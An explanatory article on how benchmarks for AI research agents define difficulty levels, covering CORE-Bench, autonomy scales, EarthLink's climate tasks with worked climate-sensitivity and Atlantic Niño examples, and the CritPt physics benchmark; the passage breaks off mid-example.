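# Difficulty levels in tests of AI research agents, from structured problems to open ones

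## What makes a research task hard for an AI agent

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out scientific research by itself, using tools such as code, data and search. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many benchmarks sort their tasks into difficulty levels, each made up of tasks that the benchmark's makers treat as equally hard. EarthLink's climate research tasks, for example, come in five levels.

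The lower levels usually contain structured problems, which have a stated question and a known answer that the agent reaches through a chain of steps. Higher levels contain semi-open problems, which state the goal and the measure of success but leave the method, and often the choice of data, to the agent. An open problem is one that nobody had solved when the test's designers set the task. Several things usually change at once from one level to the next, which makes it hard to tell why a score drops.

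### An everyday example

One of the simplest research tasks is to rerun a published paper's code on its data and check whether the numbers match. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests agents on this task, using papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The agent sets up the paper's code, runs it and answers questions about the results. A program then checks each answer against the known result.

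An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In a very simple harness, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" always tests both parts together.

The choice of harness can change a model's score a lot. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, in December 2025 Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard harness and 78% with Claude Code, which, like the model, is made by Anthropic. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard harness than with Claude Code. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared harnesses by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and found no advantage for Claude Code or OpenAI's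 Codex over METR's simpler default harnesses. So a low score on a hard level may be specific to one pairing of model and harness, and there's no general rule about which pairing is best.

Some of the difficulty also came from the grading. The CORE-Bench team reviewed the failures by hand, accepted eight answers that the grading program had marked wrong, and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%. The program had marked answers wrong over tiny rounding differences, and some questions had a second valid reading, but nobody had noticed these problems when the best agents scored around 20%.

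A program can compare numbers but can't grade a ten-page report, so test makers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a human or a judge model (an AI model that does the grading) goes through. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a rubric structured as a tree of pass-or-fail criteria, one of which is whether the values in a paper trace back to recorded outputs. The judge model graded every submission four times because, as Anthropic notes, a judge model's verdicts vary from run to run. Anthropic also notes that these verdicts need regular comparison with those of human experts.

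### Five ways to make the task harder

A test maker can make the reproduction task harder by adding steps that each depend on the one before. CORE-Bench does this with three levels, which the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page describes as ranging from interpreting results to reproducing the full paper. If an agent gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets the whole chain right with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, an agent gets all twenty steps of a twenty-step chain right only 36% of the time.

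Real tasks do get harder as the number of steps grows, but this formula can overstate how much. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in chemistry, collects results from SciCode, a set of 80 scientific programming problems divided into 338 parts. Models solved 21 to 29% of the parts but only 1.5 to 7.7% of the complete problems. If each problem had four independent parts, even the best of those models should have solved fewer than 1% of the problems. The actual rates are probably higher because a model that can do one part of an easy problem can often do the rest.

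A second way to make a task harder is to remove guidance, meaning whatever the task text tells the agent about how to do the work. The text can list every command or give only the goal. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds current systems strong on structured tasks with clear feedback and much weaker when they must interpret unstated assumptions or reproduce a method that a paper describes incompletely. It puts the ceiling on benchmarks of novel research code at around 37 to 39%. But guidance rarely changes alone. The four levels in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) run from well-defined subtasks under human guidance to ambiguous problems that the agent must define for itself, and the demand for originality rises too. ASI-Bench is an attempt to isolate the effect of guidance by setting the same project with less and less of it.

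The test maker can also set a task that has no reference answer, such as a follow-up study instead of a reproduction. The grader then has no answer key, and there is no reference solution to prove that the task is possible. Anthropic advises test makers to treat a 0% success rate over many attempts as most often a sign of a broken task. They can't infer this on an open problem, because the problem may just be very hard.

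A result can be easy to check even when there is no reference answer. For example, a computer can check a new mathematical proof if the agent writes it in a formal language. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the types of checks, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below it, and human judgment, weak signals and a model's own assessment at the bottom. Easy checks help the agent as much as the grader, since the agent can try something, look at the score and try again. Of the 100 tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), 30 have an explicit target against which the agent can measure its progress. A human result exists for the other 70, but the agent's environment provides no feedback on whether it is getting closer. The two groups also differ in scientific field and type of contribution, so the paper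 reports them separately and does not compare their scores.

Finally, the agent may have to choose the question, which very few tests require. This makes the task easier to finish, because the agent can pick an easy question, but harder to do well. The grader then has to decide whether the question was worth asking.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, scores every task from 1 to 3 on each of three scales. Two of the scales cover how far the agent must break the problem down and how carefully it must rule out misleading explanations. A total of 3 or 4 makes a task easy, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 to 9 hard. These labels are forecasts of the effort needed, and agents may find a "medium" task harder than a "hard" one.

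### Open problems and open-ended tasks

An open-ended task has many acceptable outcomes. Being open-ended is independent of being unsolved, though people often use "open" for both.

A precisely stated but unproved mathematical conjecture is open only in the sense that nobody knows the answer. A proof or a counterexample would settle it. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise collects unsolved questions and keeps those that are well defined.

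A research task can be open-ended without being an open problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such tasks in "shadow evaluations". The tasks were the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were complete but not yet public, so the original authors already had an answer, though other good answers were possible. For each task, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and web access to write its own paper, which the original authors then reviewed. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In both runs, the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its credits unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have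 preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one task with a different model and harness failed in nearly all the same ways.

Some tasks are both. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tests agents on research directions that scientists have proposed as follow-ups to their own papers and that, as far as they know, nobody has published on. One direction is to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The agent must work out which experiments would answer that, and no single score measures how well it did. Instead of giving a reference answer, the scientists list the conditions a good follow-up must meet, and a judge model grades the work against a rubric based on them.

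### The trouble with solved and unsolved problems

Test designers have to choose between problems with known answers and problems without them. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026), a paper mainly about AI systems for quantum physics, says both have drawbacks. If a problem has already been solved, the agent may look up the answer. For example, an agent with web access will mostly show how well it searches if it is asked to prove the no-cloning theorem, which says that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. This is called contamination, which means that a task's answer is in the model's training data or in sources the agent can search. If a problem hasn't been solved, there may be no way to tell whether the agent's answer is right.

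The usual defences against contamination are imperfect. A test maker can block the web or disguise the problem, but a paper's contents also appear in forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks. Using only papers published after the model was trained helps, but papers from different months may differ in difficulty, so a rise in scores could come from easier papers rather than a better agent.

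Abram proposes to generate problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. One method starts from a physical model whose phases (distinct states, like ice and water) physicists already know. The maker rewrites its equations in an unfamiliar form, adds terms that make no difference, and asks the agent where one phase changes into another. The maker knows the answer, and a search is unlikely to find it. Another method changes the constraints of a familiar problem, for instance by assigning random error rates to the parts of a quantum computer and asking for a design that suits that machine. The maker can also make many of these problems harder by increasing one quantity, such as the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) or the length of a circuit, and plot a curve that shows where the agent starts to fail. This defines difficulty much more cleanly than a set of levels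 does, because only one thing changes.

Planted problems are less realistic than actual research because they guarantee that there is something to find. Abram makes this point about a related test, in which the maker hides an error in a paper. Telling an agent to find the error reveals that there is one. Reviewing the paper without that information is far harder, because the agent must also judge whether anything is wrong. Generated problems also can't test whether an agent picks good questions.

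Other test makers have found partial solutions to this dilemma. Kirgis and colleagues use answers that exist but haven't been published, which deals with contamination but takes days of expert time per paper. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so Nie and colleagues use automated validators to screen candidate answers to unsolved questions, and human experts to verify what remains. The validators don't establish that an answer is correct, so the process is still limited by how much the experts can check. A proof checker removes most of the dilemma where it can do the verifying, but that covers only a small part of science.

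### Difficulty and autonomy

Autonomy scales look a lot like difficulty levels, and it's easy to read one as the other. A difficulty level describes a task. An autonomy level describes how much a system does without people. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey by one of the builders of early robot scientists, uses six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
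|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs the calculations or searches that someone requests | Everything else |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as a data analysis | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
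| 4 | Forms subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and runs long programmes on them | Nothing within the discovery process |

King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance. He says a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work.

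Li and colleagues give a more formal definition, built on feedback loops that sit inside one another. In the computational loop, evidence from software changes a decision that matters scientifically, such as which molecule to try next. The physical loop adds a real experiment whose results feed back into the work. In the outermost loop the agent uses what it has learned to choose new scientific questions. A loop counts as closed only if it runs to completion with no mandatory human gate, meaning a point where the work can't go on until a person steps in. Writing *C* = 1 for a closed loop and 0 otherwise, the autonomy level of a run is

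$$L = 1 + C_{\text{comp}} + C_{\text{phys}} + C_{\text{sci}}$$

An outer loop counts as closed only if the inner ones are, so the level runs from 1 to 4. Having a person watch or be able to press an emergency stop doesn't lower a system's level, but requiring a person's approval does. AutoLabs, which writes and corrects its own laboratory procedures, stays at level 2 because a human must verify each procedure before the equipment runs it. Li and colleagues found no system at level 4.

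The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the problem. Suppose an agent with a laboratory robot must find which of ten temperatures gives the most product in a reaction. If it measures the yield after each experiment, picks the next temperature and eventually stops, all without human approval, the run reaches level 3 on both scales. A robot that tested all ten temperatures in a fixed order would find the same answer but would be at level 1 on Li and colleagues' scale.

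This happens in practice as well. Among the runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, nine ran a closed loop. Seven of those did little more than mechanically rerun their own experiments, and an eighth rested on its authors' word. The only one with outside validation inside the loop dated from before agents built on language models. (The survey warns that its two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about simpler matters, such as whether a system's code was public.)

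The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Ding and colleagues label a closed loop level 4, while King labels it level 3. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, level 4 means working independently on objectives that people have set. Only level 5 includes choosing the objectives, which Li and colleagues place at level 4.

The hardest tasks require a good deal of autonomy because the agent must choose the research question itself. But an agent can also work autonomously on easy tasks, so a long run without human help is evidence of ability only if a fixed procedure or a quick search would have failed at the task.

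## EarthLink: five levels of climate research tasks

EarthLink is a research agent for climate science, built mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *EarthLink*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided climate research into five difficulty levels and gave the agent 36 tasks from the first four. A later version of the agent also attempted the open problem of finding early signs of a climate event called the Atlantic Niño.

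A scientist gives EarthLink a request in ordinary language. The agent drafts several plans and merges them into one, which the scientist can edit. It then writes the analysis code, fixes any errors, draws charts and summarises the results. Much of its data comes from CMIP6, a shared archive of output from over a hundred climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land.

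### The levels and their tasks

| Level | Tasks | What the agent must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple statistical analysis | 23 | Calculate averages, seasonal cycles and trends, and compare them with observations | Check how well climate models reproduce seasonal rainfall |
| 2. Mechanistic diagnosis | 6 | Combine several simulation experiments using a physical relationship | Estimate how much a climate model warms when carbon dioxide doubles |
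| 3. Complex scientific reasoning | 6 | Break a phenomenon into parts and apply more advanced methods | Tell two types of El Niño apart |
| 4. Semi-open problem | 1 | Choose the data and narrow down an uncertain projection | Narrow the range of projected warming in Africa over the next 20 years |
| 5. Fully open problem | 0 | Read the literature, form an idea, then design and carry out a study | None |

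The Level 1 tasks are routine. The supplement to a later paper on the system, *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*, shows the rainfall task in full. The request specifies 21 climate models to rank, the dataset to compare them with and the period, 1985 to 2014. EarthLink converted all the rainfall figures to millimetres a day, put them on the same grid and compared them in eleven regions. It found that the climate models were typically 13 to 16% too dry in the Amazon and 3 to 6% too wet across the tropics. The agent had to choose some details, such as which regions to use and how to combine several error measures into one ranking, but the request specified most of the rest.

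At Level 3, the choices are more likely to change the scientific result. The task is to find out how well climate models reproduce two types of El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. One type is strongest in the eastern Pacific and the other in the centre. The supplement compares two of EarthLink's draft plans for this task. The first did not remove the long-term warming trend from the data, which could make recent years look like El Niño events. The second removed the trend but sorted events into types on a temperature difference of only 0.1 °C between two regions. Code based on either plan could have run without error messages. The merged plan removed the trend and raised the threshold to 0.5 °C.

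The only Level 4 task uses emergent constraints, a way of using past observations to narrow the range of projections. Climate models that simulate faster warming over recent decades often project faster future warming too. If this relationship is strong enough, scientists can use observed warming to judge which projections are more believable. The task list gives the target as temperature trends in Africa, but the main text describes projections for cities around the world, including Bangkok, Delhi and London, from 2041 to 2060. EarthLink took the formula for one version of the method from the literature and wrote its own code for it. Guo and colleagues found that the code closely matched scripts written by experts.

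The team would like future agents to reach Level 5, where they would have to form new ideas and solve problems with no guidance and no known answer. The July 2025 paper has no Level 5 tasks.

### A Level 2 task, step by step

Two of the six Level 2 tasks are about equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A climate model can take thousands of simulated years to stop warming, so climate scientists usually estimate the final figure from a shorter run. They quadruple the carbon dioxide at the start, keep it there, and compare the results with a control run in which carbon dioxide is unchanged.

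For each year, they record the warming since the start, *T*, and the energy imbalance, *N*, which is how much more energy the planet absorbs than it gives off. The imbalance is largest at the beginning. As the planet warms, it gives off more energy and the imbalance shrinks, roughly along a straight line:

$$N = F - \alpha T$$

Here *F* is the imbalance that the extra carbon dioxide causes before any warming, and *α* is how much more energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. Fitting a line through the yearly points, which is a regression, gives both numbers. Warming stops when *N* reaches zero, at *T = F/α*. This is the warming from a quadrupling, or two doublings. Each doubling adds about the same push, so the scientists halve it:

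$$\text{ECS} = \frac{F}{2\alpha}$$

Suppose the line gives *F* = 7.4 watts per square metre and *α* = 1.2 watts per square metre per degree. The climate model would eventually warm by about 6.2 °C, so its climate sensitivity is about 3.1 °C.

EarthLink picked the right experiments from the archive and ran the regression. Its estimates fell within the ranges in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This is a loose check, because the panel considers anything between 2 and 5 °C a serious possibility, and a wrong calculation could easily land in that range. Researchers have published sensitivity estimates for many individual CMIP6 models, so a model-by-model comparison would be a much stricter test.

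Guo and colleagues also told EarthLink to estimate climate sensitivity without regression. The agent took the warming from late in the run, when the temperature had nearly levelled off, and scaled it down to a single doubling of carbon dioxide. It assumed that radiative forcing rises in proportion to the carbon dioxide concentration.

This method has two problems. First, the planet is still warming when the measurement is taken. Suppose the climate model in the example has warmed by 5.4 °C near the end of the run. Halving that gives 2.7 °C, which is too low because there is still 0.8 °C of warming to come. Second, the method assumes that the push is proportional to the added carbon dioxide. A quadrupling adds three times as much carbon dioxide as a doubling, so under that assumption the warming should be divided by three, which gives an even lower 1.8 °C. The push actually rises with the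 logarithm of the concentration, which is why the regression method divides by two.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the second estimate was less accurate, but treat the attempt as a sign of human-like physical intuition. That seems too generous, because scaling down the final temperature is a well-known shortcut that the agent may have remembered. The attempt does show that EarthLink can find another method when someone rules out the standard one. It also illustrates a risk they raise themselves, that the agent's code may run perfectly and still produce a "plausibly wrong" result. A sensitivity of 1.8 °C is low, but someone who didn't know the subject would have no reason to question it.

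### How the reviewers graded the work

Climate scientists gave each task separate marks out of 5 for the plan, the code, and the charts and written results. A plan gets 5 if it's complete and rigorous, and 4 if it includes unnecessary steps that don't affect the result. Code gets 5 if it works with little or no debugging. It gets 4 if the final results are correct but the agent needed many attempts, for example more than 15 rounds of debugging, and 3 if the agent completed only part of the task. Charts lose one point for small flaws such as a missing label, and two for obvious errors in the axes or units.

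The paper counts a score of 4 or more as practically useful and comparable to a junior researcher's work. EarthLink reached that score on 16 of the 36 tasks, or 44%. No junior researchers did the same tasks, so the comparison depends entirely on the team's descriptions of the scores, which are inconsistent. The comparison to junior work appears in the results section, but the methods section calls scores above 4 "expert-level" and scores between 2.5 and 4 ready for research with minor oversight. A task that scored 3.9 would therefore fall short of junior work according to the results section but be nearly ready to use according to the methods section.

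It's also unclear how many people did the grading. The results section mentions five independent climate scientists, and the methods section says that three experts graded each task. These could both be true if three people from a group of five graded each task, but the paper doesn't explain this. It also doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed, or whether anyone edited EarthLink's plans before the graded runs. Any edits would matter because planning was the agent's strongest area, ahead of coding and visualisation.

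Combining the three marks into one score hides some important differences. If the score is a simple average, a task with 5 for the plan, 5 for the code and 2 for the results gets 4, even though a 2 for results means that the text and charts clearly contradict each other. A sound analysis with 4 for the plan, 4 for the code and 3 for the results because of an ugly chart gets about 3.7.

EarthLink fell short of the 4-point mark on 20 tasks, but Levels 2 to 4 contain only 13, so at least seven of the failures were on the simple statistics of Level 1. Yet Guo and colleagues write that EarthLink understood the Level 1 tasks correctly and produced accurate results, though its charts were "somewhat crude". If both the scores and this description are right, many of the low scores probably came from untidy charts or long debugging, and the 4-point mark is a poor measure of whether the science was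 correct.

### What changes from one level to the next

The levels are supposed to rise in scientific complexity, but they also differ in subject and in how much guidance the agent gets. The two climate sensitivity tasks, Tasks 24 and 25, are both at Level 2. In Task 24 the agent chooses its own method, while in Task 25 it is given one, such as the regression above. Knowing which method to use is a large part of the problem, yet the two tasks have the same level.

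Tasks at the higher levels often come with more guidance. In two of the six Level 3 tasks, the agent must classify El Niño events with a particular published method, and the tasks differ only in the method. A third specifies wavelet analysis, a technique for finding repeating cycles in data, to measure how often El Niño returns. Even the Level 4 task specifies emergent constraints as the method, and for the city projections the team told EarthLink which two approaches to use. The agent still had to write the code and choose suitable tools, but it had less freedom than in Task 24.

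Some tasks seem to be placed at their level mostly because of their subject. One Level 3 task is to assess how well climate models simulate the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Most Level 1 tasks also involve checking a climate model against observations, but the currents are harder to analyse than rainfall and require more specialist knowledge. Two Level 2 tasks, by contrast, compare temperature and rainfall under different future scenarios, which requires more data than a Level 1 task but not much understanding of mechanisms.

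The paper's descriptions also overlap. It presents detecting climate change and attributing warming to its causes as open-ended questions with no known answer, but its task list has detection at Level 2 and attribution at Level 3.

If EarthLink scored lower at Level 3 than at Level 2, the reason could be that the reasoning was harder, that ocean data is awkward to work with, or that the agent misread a published method. Tasks 24 and 25 come close to the design of ASI-Bench, where only the guidance changes, but one pair of tasks is too few to measure the effect of guidance.

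### How little a small level can show

Suppose an agent passes all six tasks at Level 2. Its true success rate on similar tasks could still be well below 100%, because a weaker agent would sometimes pass all six by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tasks in a row is *pⁿ*. The lower end of a standard 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

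Level 2 and Level 3 have six tasks each, so a perfect score at either level would fit any success rate from about 54% to 100%. A pass on the single task at Level 4 would give almost no information, because it would fit any rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Passing all 23 tasks at Level 1 would give a much more useful range of 85% to 100%.

Comparing two small levels is even harder. If an agent passed all six tasks at Level 2 and only two of six at Level 3, the difference would just miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time if the levels were equally hard. The difference would be significant only if the agent passed at most one task at Level 3.

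The actual result of 16 out of 36 is less uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 62%. But all of these calculations treat the tasks as independent, and many of EarthLink's tasks are similar, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals indicate. The 23 tasks at Level 1 come from five templates, which the team applied to different quantities such as rainfall, sea ice and wind. An agent that can do one task from a template can probably do most of the others. At Level 3, three of the six tasks are about El Niño.

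EarthLink saves successful plans and code in its memory and looks them up when it gets a similar request. This is useful for scientists, but in a test it means the score on one task may also depend on which tasks came before it. The first rainfall task might be harder for EarthLink than the third, even if they're equally difficult for an agent without a memory.

### The later version

The later version of EarthLink uses GPT-5 throughout, while the first used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The abstract of *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* describes more than 500 analysis tools and over 5 petabytes of data, up from 1.5 in the July 2025 paper. It again compares the agent's performance to that of junior scientists, this time based on over 900 expert scores.

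More scores give a better estimate of what experts think of EarthLink's work on the tasks it did, but they don't show how well it would do on other tasks. If the test still had 36 tasks with three marks each, 900 scores would mean more than eight reviewers per task. That would greatly reduce the effect of disagreement between reviewers, but the one task at Level 4 would be no more representative of semi-open problems.

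The harness also allows more retries. According to the supplement, the agent can debug each attempt for up to 30 rounds, then start over once. A separate agent checks the results for problems such as empty files or missing values, and another improves the charts. Because the language model, the harness and the data all changed, a higher score wouldn't show which change had helped. The checking agent may also miss some scientific mistakes, such as a wrong value for climate sensitivity, because they don't necessarily produce empty files or missing values.

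The supplement's examples of graded tasks stop at Level 4. The open problems, which involve attempts at scientific discovery, are in a separate chapter.

### Forecasting the Atlantic Niño

In some northern summers, the eastern Atlantic near the equator becomes unusually warm. This is called the Atlantic Niño, and it is similar to the better-known El Niño in the Pacific. It affects marine life and the climate of the surrounding region, but it is hard to predict because it develops and fades quickly.

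The team asked EarthLink to predict the event eight months ahead, using only data up to November to forecast temperatures for the following June to August. The target was a correlation above 0.5 between the forecast and actual temperatures, where 1 would mean that their ups and downs matched perfectly. The request suggested some forecasting methods and asked for a physical explanation. The task was a candidate open problem because scientists had struggled to forecast the event that far ahead, but it has the form of a semi-open problem because the team had already chosen the question and the measure of success.

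EarthLink looked for signals that tended to come before warm or cool summers in the Atlantic and settled on two. The first is the autumn change in the air pressure difference between the eastern and western equatorial Atlantic, which had a correlation of about −0.35 to −0.39 with the next summer's temperatures. The second is the November sea level in the western equatorial Atlantic, which had a correlation of about −0.26.

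The physical explanation starts with the trade winds, which normally blow from east to west and push warm water towards Brazil. Cold water then rises near the surface on the African side. If a change in the air pressure difference weakens these winds, a slow wave travels east below the surface and pushes the cold water deeper there. Less cold water reaches the surface, so the eastern Atlantic warms, which weakens the winds further. An unusually low sea level in the west in November is a sign that the warm water has already started to spread.

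To test the forecasts, EarthLink predicted the summer of 1995 using models trained only on earlier years, then retrained them to predict 1996, and continued this way to 2023. The best of its three methods, gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), reached a correlation of about 0.46. The other two reached 0.36 and 0.37. Assuming that November's temperature pattern would continue gave about 0.13, and forecasts based only on El Niño in the Pacific gave roughly zero.

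EarthLink therefore narrowly missed its target. It reported this clearly in its summary, along with the fact that the forecasts underestimated the extremes. With the simplest method, the predicted temperature swings were only about a quarter as large as they should have been. This matters for a warning system because people most want to know about the extreme years.

The result is also quite uncertain because it's based on only 29 summers. The 95% interval for the best correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.71, which includes both the 0.5 target and the 0.13 that EarthLink got by assuming November's pattern would last. The supplement describes the improvement over that simple forecast as significant, but this interval doesn't support that claim. Comparing the two forecasts' errors directly, year by year, would be more informative.

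The way EarthLink chose its signals is another problem. According to its plan, it first looked for correlations across 1979 to 2023, and then tested its forecasts on 1995 to 2023. The forecast for 2010, for example, didn't use the 2010 temperature for training, but it relied on signals chosen partly because they worked in 2010. This usually makes forecasts look better than they are. To avoid it, the agent would have to choose the signals again for every forecast year, using only data from earlier years.

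The plan's main list had at least 18 candidate signals, and a signal could stay in if a correlation at least as strong as its own would arise by chance no more than 10% of the time. Even if none were connected to the Atlantic Niño, one or two would be expected to pass. With 44 years of data, a correlation of 0.26 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which is close to the limit. The case for the sea level signal is therefore rather weak on its own, although the signal has a sensible physical explanation and was the most important input in the decision-tree methods. The air pressure signal is stronger. The summers since 2023 weren't in the data that EarthLink searched, so they would offer a small but clean test of both signals.

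### Were the drivers new?

The EarthLink team makes two strong claims about this result in the abstract of *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*. They say that the agent discovered "previously unrecognized drivers" of the Atlantic Niño, and that this is the first demonstration of an AI forming and verifying a new physical mechanism by itself.

EarthLink's tests measure how well the signals predict temperatures, so they can't establish either claim. Whether a signal is new depends on what other scientists have already published. EarthLink's plan for the task includes dozens of indices and several statistical checks, but no step to find out whether anyone had proposed the two signals before.

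The most relevant comparison is with *Multi‐Season Lead Prediction of Atlantic Niño Facilitated by Pacific Ocean Precursors* (2025), a paper by human researchers in *Geophysical Research Letters*. They looked for early signs in the Pacific, where the changes linked to El Niño last longer, and used these signs to predict past Atlantic Niños with some skill up to three seasons ahead. EarthLink aimed for about the same lead time.

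This paper shows that EarthLink wasn't the first to find a way of forecasting the event several seasons ahead. It doesn't show that EarthLink's drivers were already known, because the human researchers found their signals in the Pacific, while both of EarthLink's are in the Atlantic. It also raises a scientific disagreement, because EarthLink concluded that the Pacific was of little use eight months in advance.

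Both results could be right. EarthLink's forecast from El Niño alone used a single number, the November temperature in one part of the central Pacific. The Pacific may contain useful signals that this number doesn't capture, or El Niño may matter only in combination with conditions in the Atlantic. The two studies may also differ in how they count lead time and which years they include. To settle this, someone would have to test both sets of signals on the same years, with the same November cut-off, and check whether adding the Atlantic signals improves a forecast that already includes the Pacific ones.

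The physical mechanism is also only partly new. Oceanographers already knew that changes in the wind over the western Atlantic can set off waves that travel along the equator and lead to Atlantic Niños. EarthLink's plan, written before the agent had analysed any data, mentions these waves and the feedback between wind and temperature, and lists the November sea level and the air pressure difference among the things to check. So EarthLink started from known physics and picked the two most useful signals from a long list of reasonable candidates, as human researchers often do. The discovery, if there is one, is that these two signals may already be visible in autumn. That would be a useful finding, but a smaller one than a new mechanism.

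According to PreventionWeb, the oceanographer Marie-Lou Bachèlery spent a year and a half trying to predict extreme warm and cold events in the Atlantic with climate models before concluding that it didn't work. Her team then turned to AI methods and got forecasts three to four months ahead. EarthLink aimed for about twice that lead time, but its correlation was low, so the two results aren't equally reliable.

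### A problem with a question of EarthLink's own

Another task in the supplement is closer to the original description of Level 5, because the agent had to come up with the hypothesis itself. The team gave EarthLink a review paper about how the tropical oceans affect one another and asked it to propose a new causal link between the tropics and sea ice, then test that link.

EarthLink proposed that polar sea ice responds when the tropical Atlantic and Indian Oceans are warm compared with the Pacific. It defined an index of this difference by subtracting the Pacific's temperature from the average of the other two. According to the hypothesis, changes in the atmosphere affect the ice within weeks or months, and slower changes in the ocean and upper atmosphere follow over 6 to 18 months. The supplement presents this as a new discovery that could help predict sea ice 12 to 20 months ahead in some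 regions.

A task like this is hard to grade because the request asked for something new. An agent will naturally describe its answer as new whether or not it is, and only a comparison with earlier research can confirm that. The risk of finding patterns by chance is also greater. EarthLink planned to compare three versions of its index with three measures of sea ice in seven regions, at 49 delays of up to two years in either direction, for a total of 3,087 correlations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 150 of these would look significant even if the tropics had no effect on sea ice.

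EarthLink's plan includes a good safeguard against this. It compares the results with climate simulations that exclude outside influences such as rising greenhouse gases, which helps to show whether a pattern is stronger than natural variation can produce. But choosing the best delay for each region after looking at the data still makes the links appear stronger than they are. A forecast for later years would be a more convincing test of the 12-to-20-month delay.

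### Two schemes with four levels

*Act As a Real Researcher* (June 2026) has a larger share of open-ended tasks. About 13% of its tasks are at the most open-ended of its four levels, while EarthLink's set of 36 had one semi-open task and none above that level. But guidance and originality change together in these levels, so a lower score at the top level wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

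OpenSciToolBench (July 2026) also has four levels, and sets them partly by the number of tools a task requires. A tool count is easier to apply consistently than a label such as "complex scientific reasoning", because two people can count the tools and get the same answer.

A task that needs more tools doesn't necessarily involve harder decisions. EarthLink's rainfall task needs tools to load data from 21 climate models, convert the units, match the grids, separate land from sea and draw the charts, but these steps are standard and the request specifies most of the choices. Estimating climate sensitivity can take little more than one regression, but the agent has to know which simulations to use and why it should divide by two. A benchmark that ranked tasks only by the number of tools would probably place the rainfall task above the climate sensitivity task.

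## CritPt and FrontierScience: long problems with known answers

Climate scientists had to grade EarthLink's work because a report or chart has no single right version. CritPt, a physics benchmark from September 2025, instead consists of structured problems whose answers a program can check. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges from their own unpublished research, in fields from quantum computing to astrophysics. Each challenge is about the size of a junior researcher's first project and took over 40 hours of expert work to create.

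TPBench, released earlier in 2025, has 57 theoretical physics problems in five levels, from undergraduate exercises to research. Models could solve many of the easier problems but few of the research ones. CritPt covers only the top of that range. It provides easier tasks by breaking each challenge into two to four smaller questions called checkpoints, 190 in all. Checkpoints stay on the subject of their challenge, whereas EarthLink often changes subject between levels.

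### Answers that are hard to guess

Each challenge gives the background and assumptions, followed by one question. The questions are not multiple choice, and each answer is a number, a formula or a short piece of code. One challenge, shown in Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), requires eleven coefficients in a formula from gravity theory. An answer with several parts counts only if every part is right, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

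The model first writes out its solution in any form, then copies the final answer into a template, so that formatting rules don't interfere with the physics. A program compares the result with the reference answer. It accepts numbers within a margin that an expert chose, uses algebra software to recognise equivalent formulas, and runs submitted code on test inputs. It doesn't check the derivation, so a flawed argument passes if it reaches the right formula, and a good argument gets no credit if the last line has a wrong sign.

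Unpublished problems also limit contamination. Adding web search to OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had a tool for running code, raised its CritPt score only from 9.4% to 11.7%.

### The published example, step by step

The team published one challenge with its solution and kept the other 70 for testing. The public one is about catching errors in a quantum computer.

Quantum computers make frequent errors. One defence is to encode two qubits of information in four physical qubits, so that checks reveal most errors, and to discard any run that fails a check. In this challenge, the errors come from two-qubit operations called gates, each of which goes wrong with probability *p*. A gate that goes wrong produces one of 15 equally likely errors. The solver must find the fidelity *F*, the chance that the final state is correct.

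Checkpoint 1 has two noisy gates and no checks. Each gate links a separate pair of qubits. Three of the 15 errors happen to leave a pair's state unchanged and the other 12 damage it, so a pair survives with probability 1 − 12*p*/15. Both pairs must survive:

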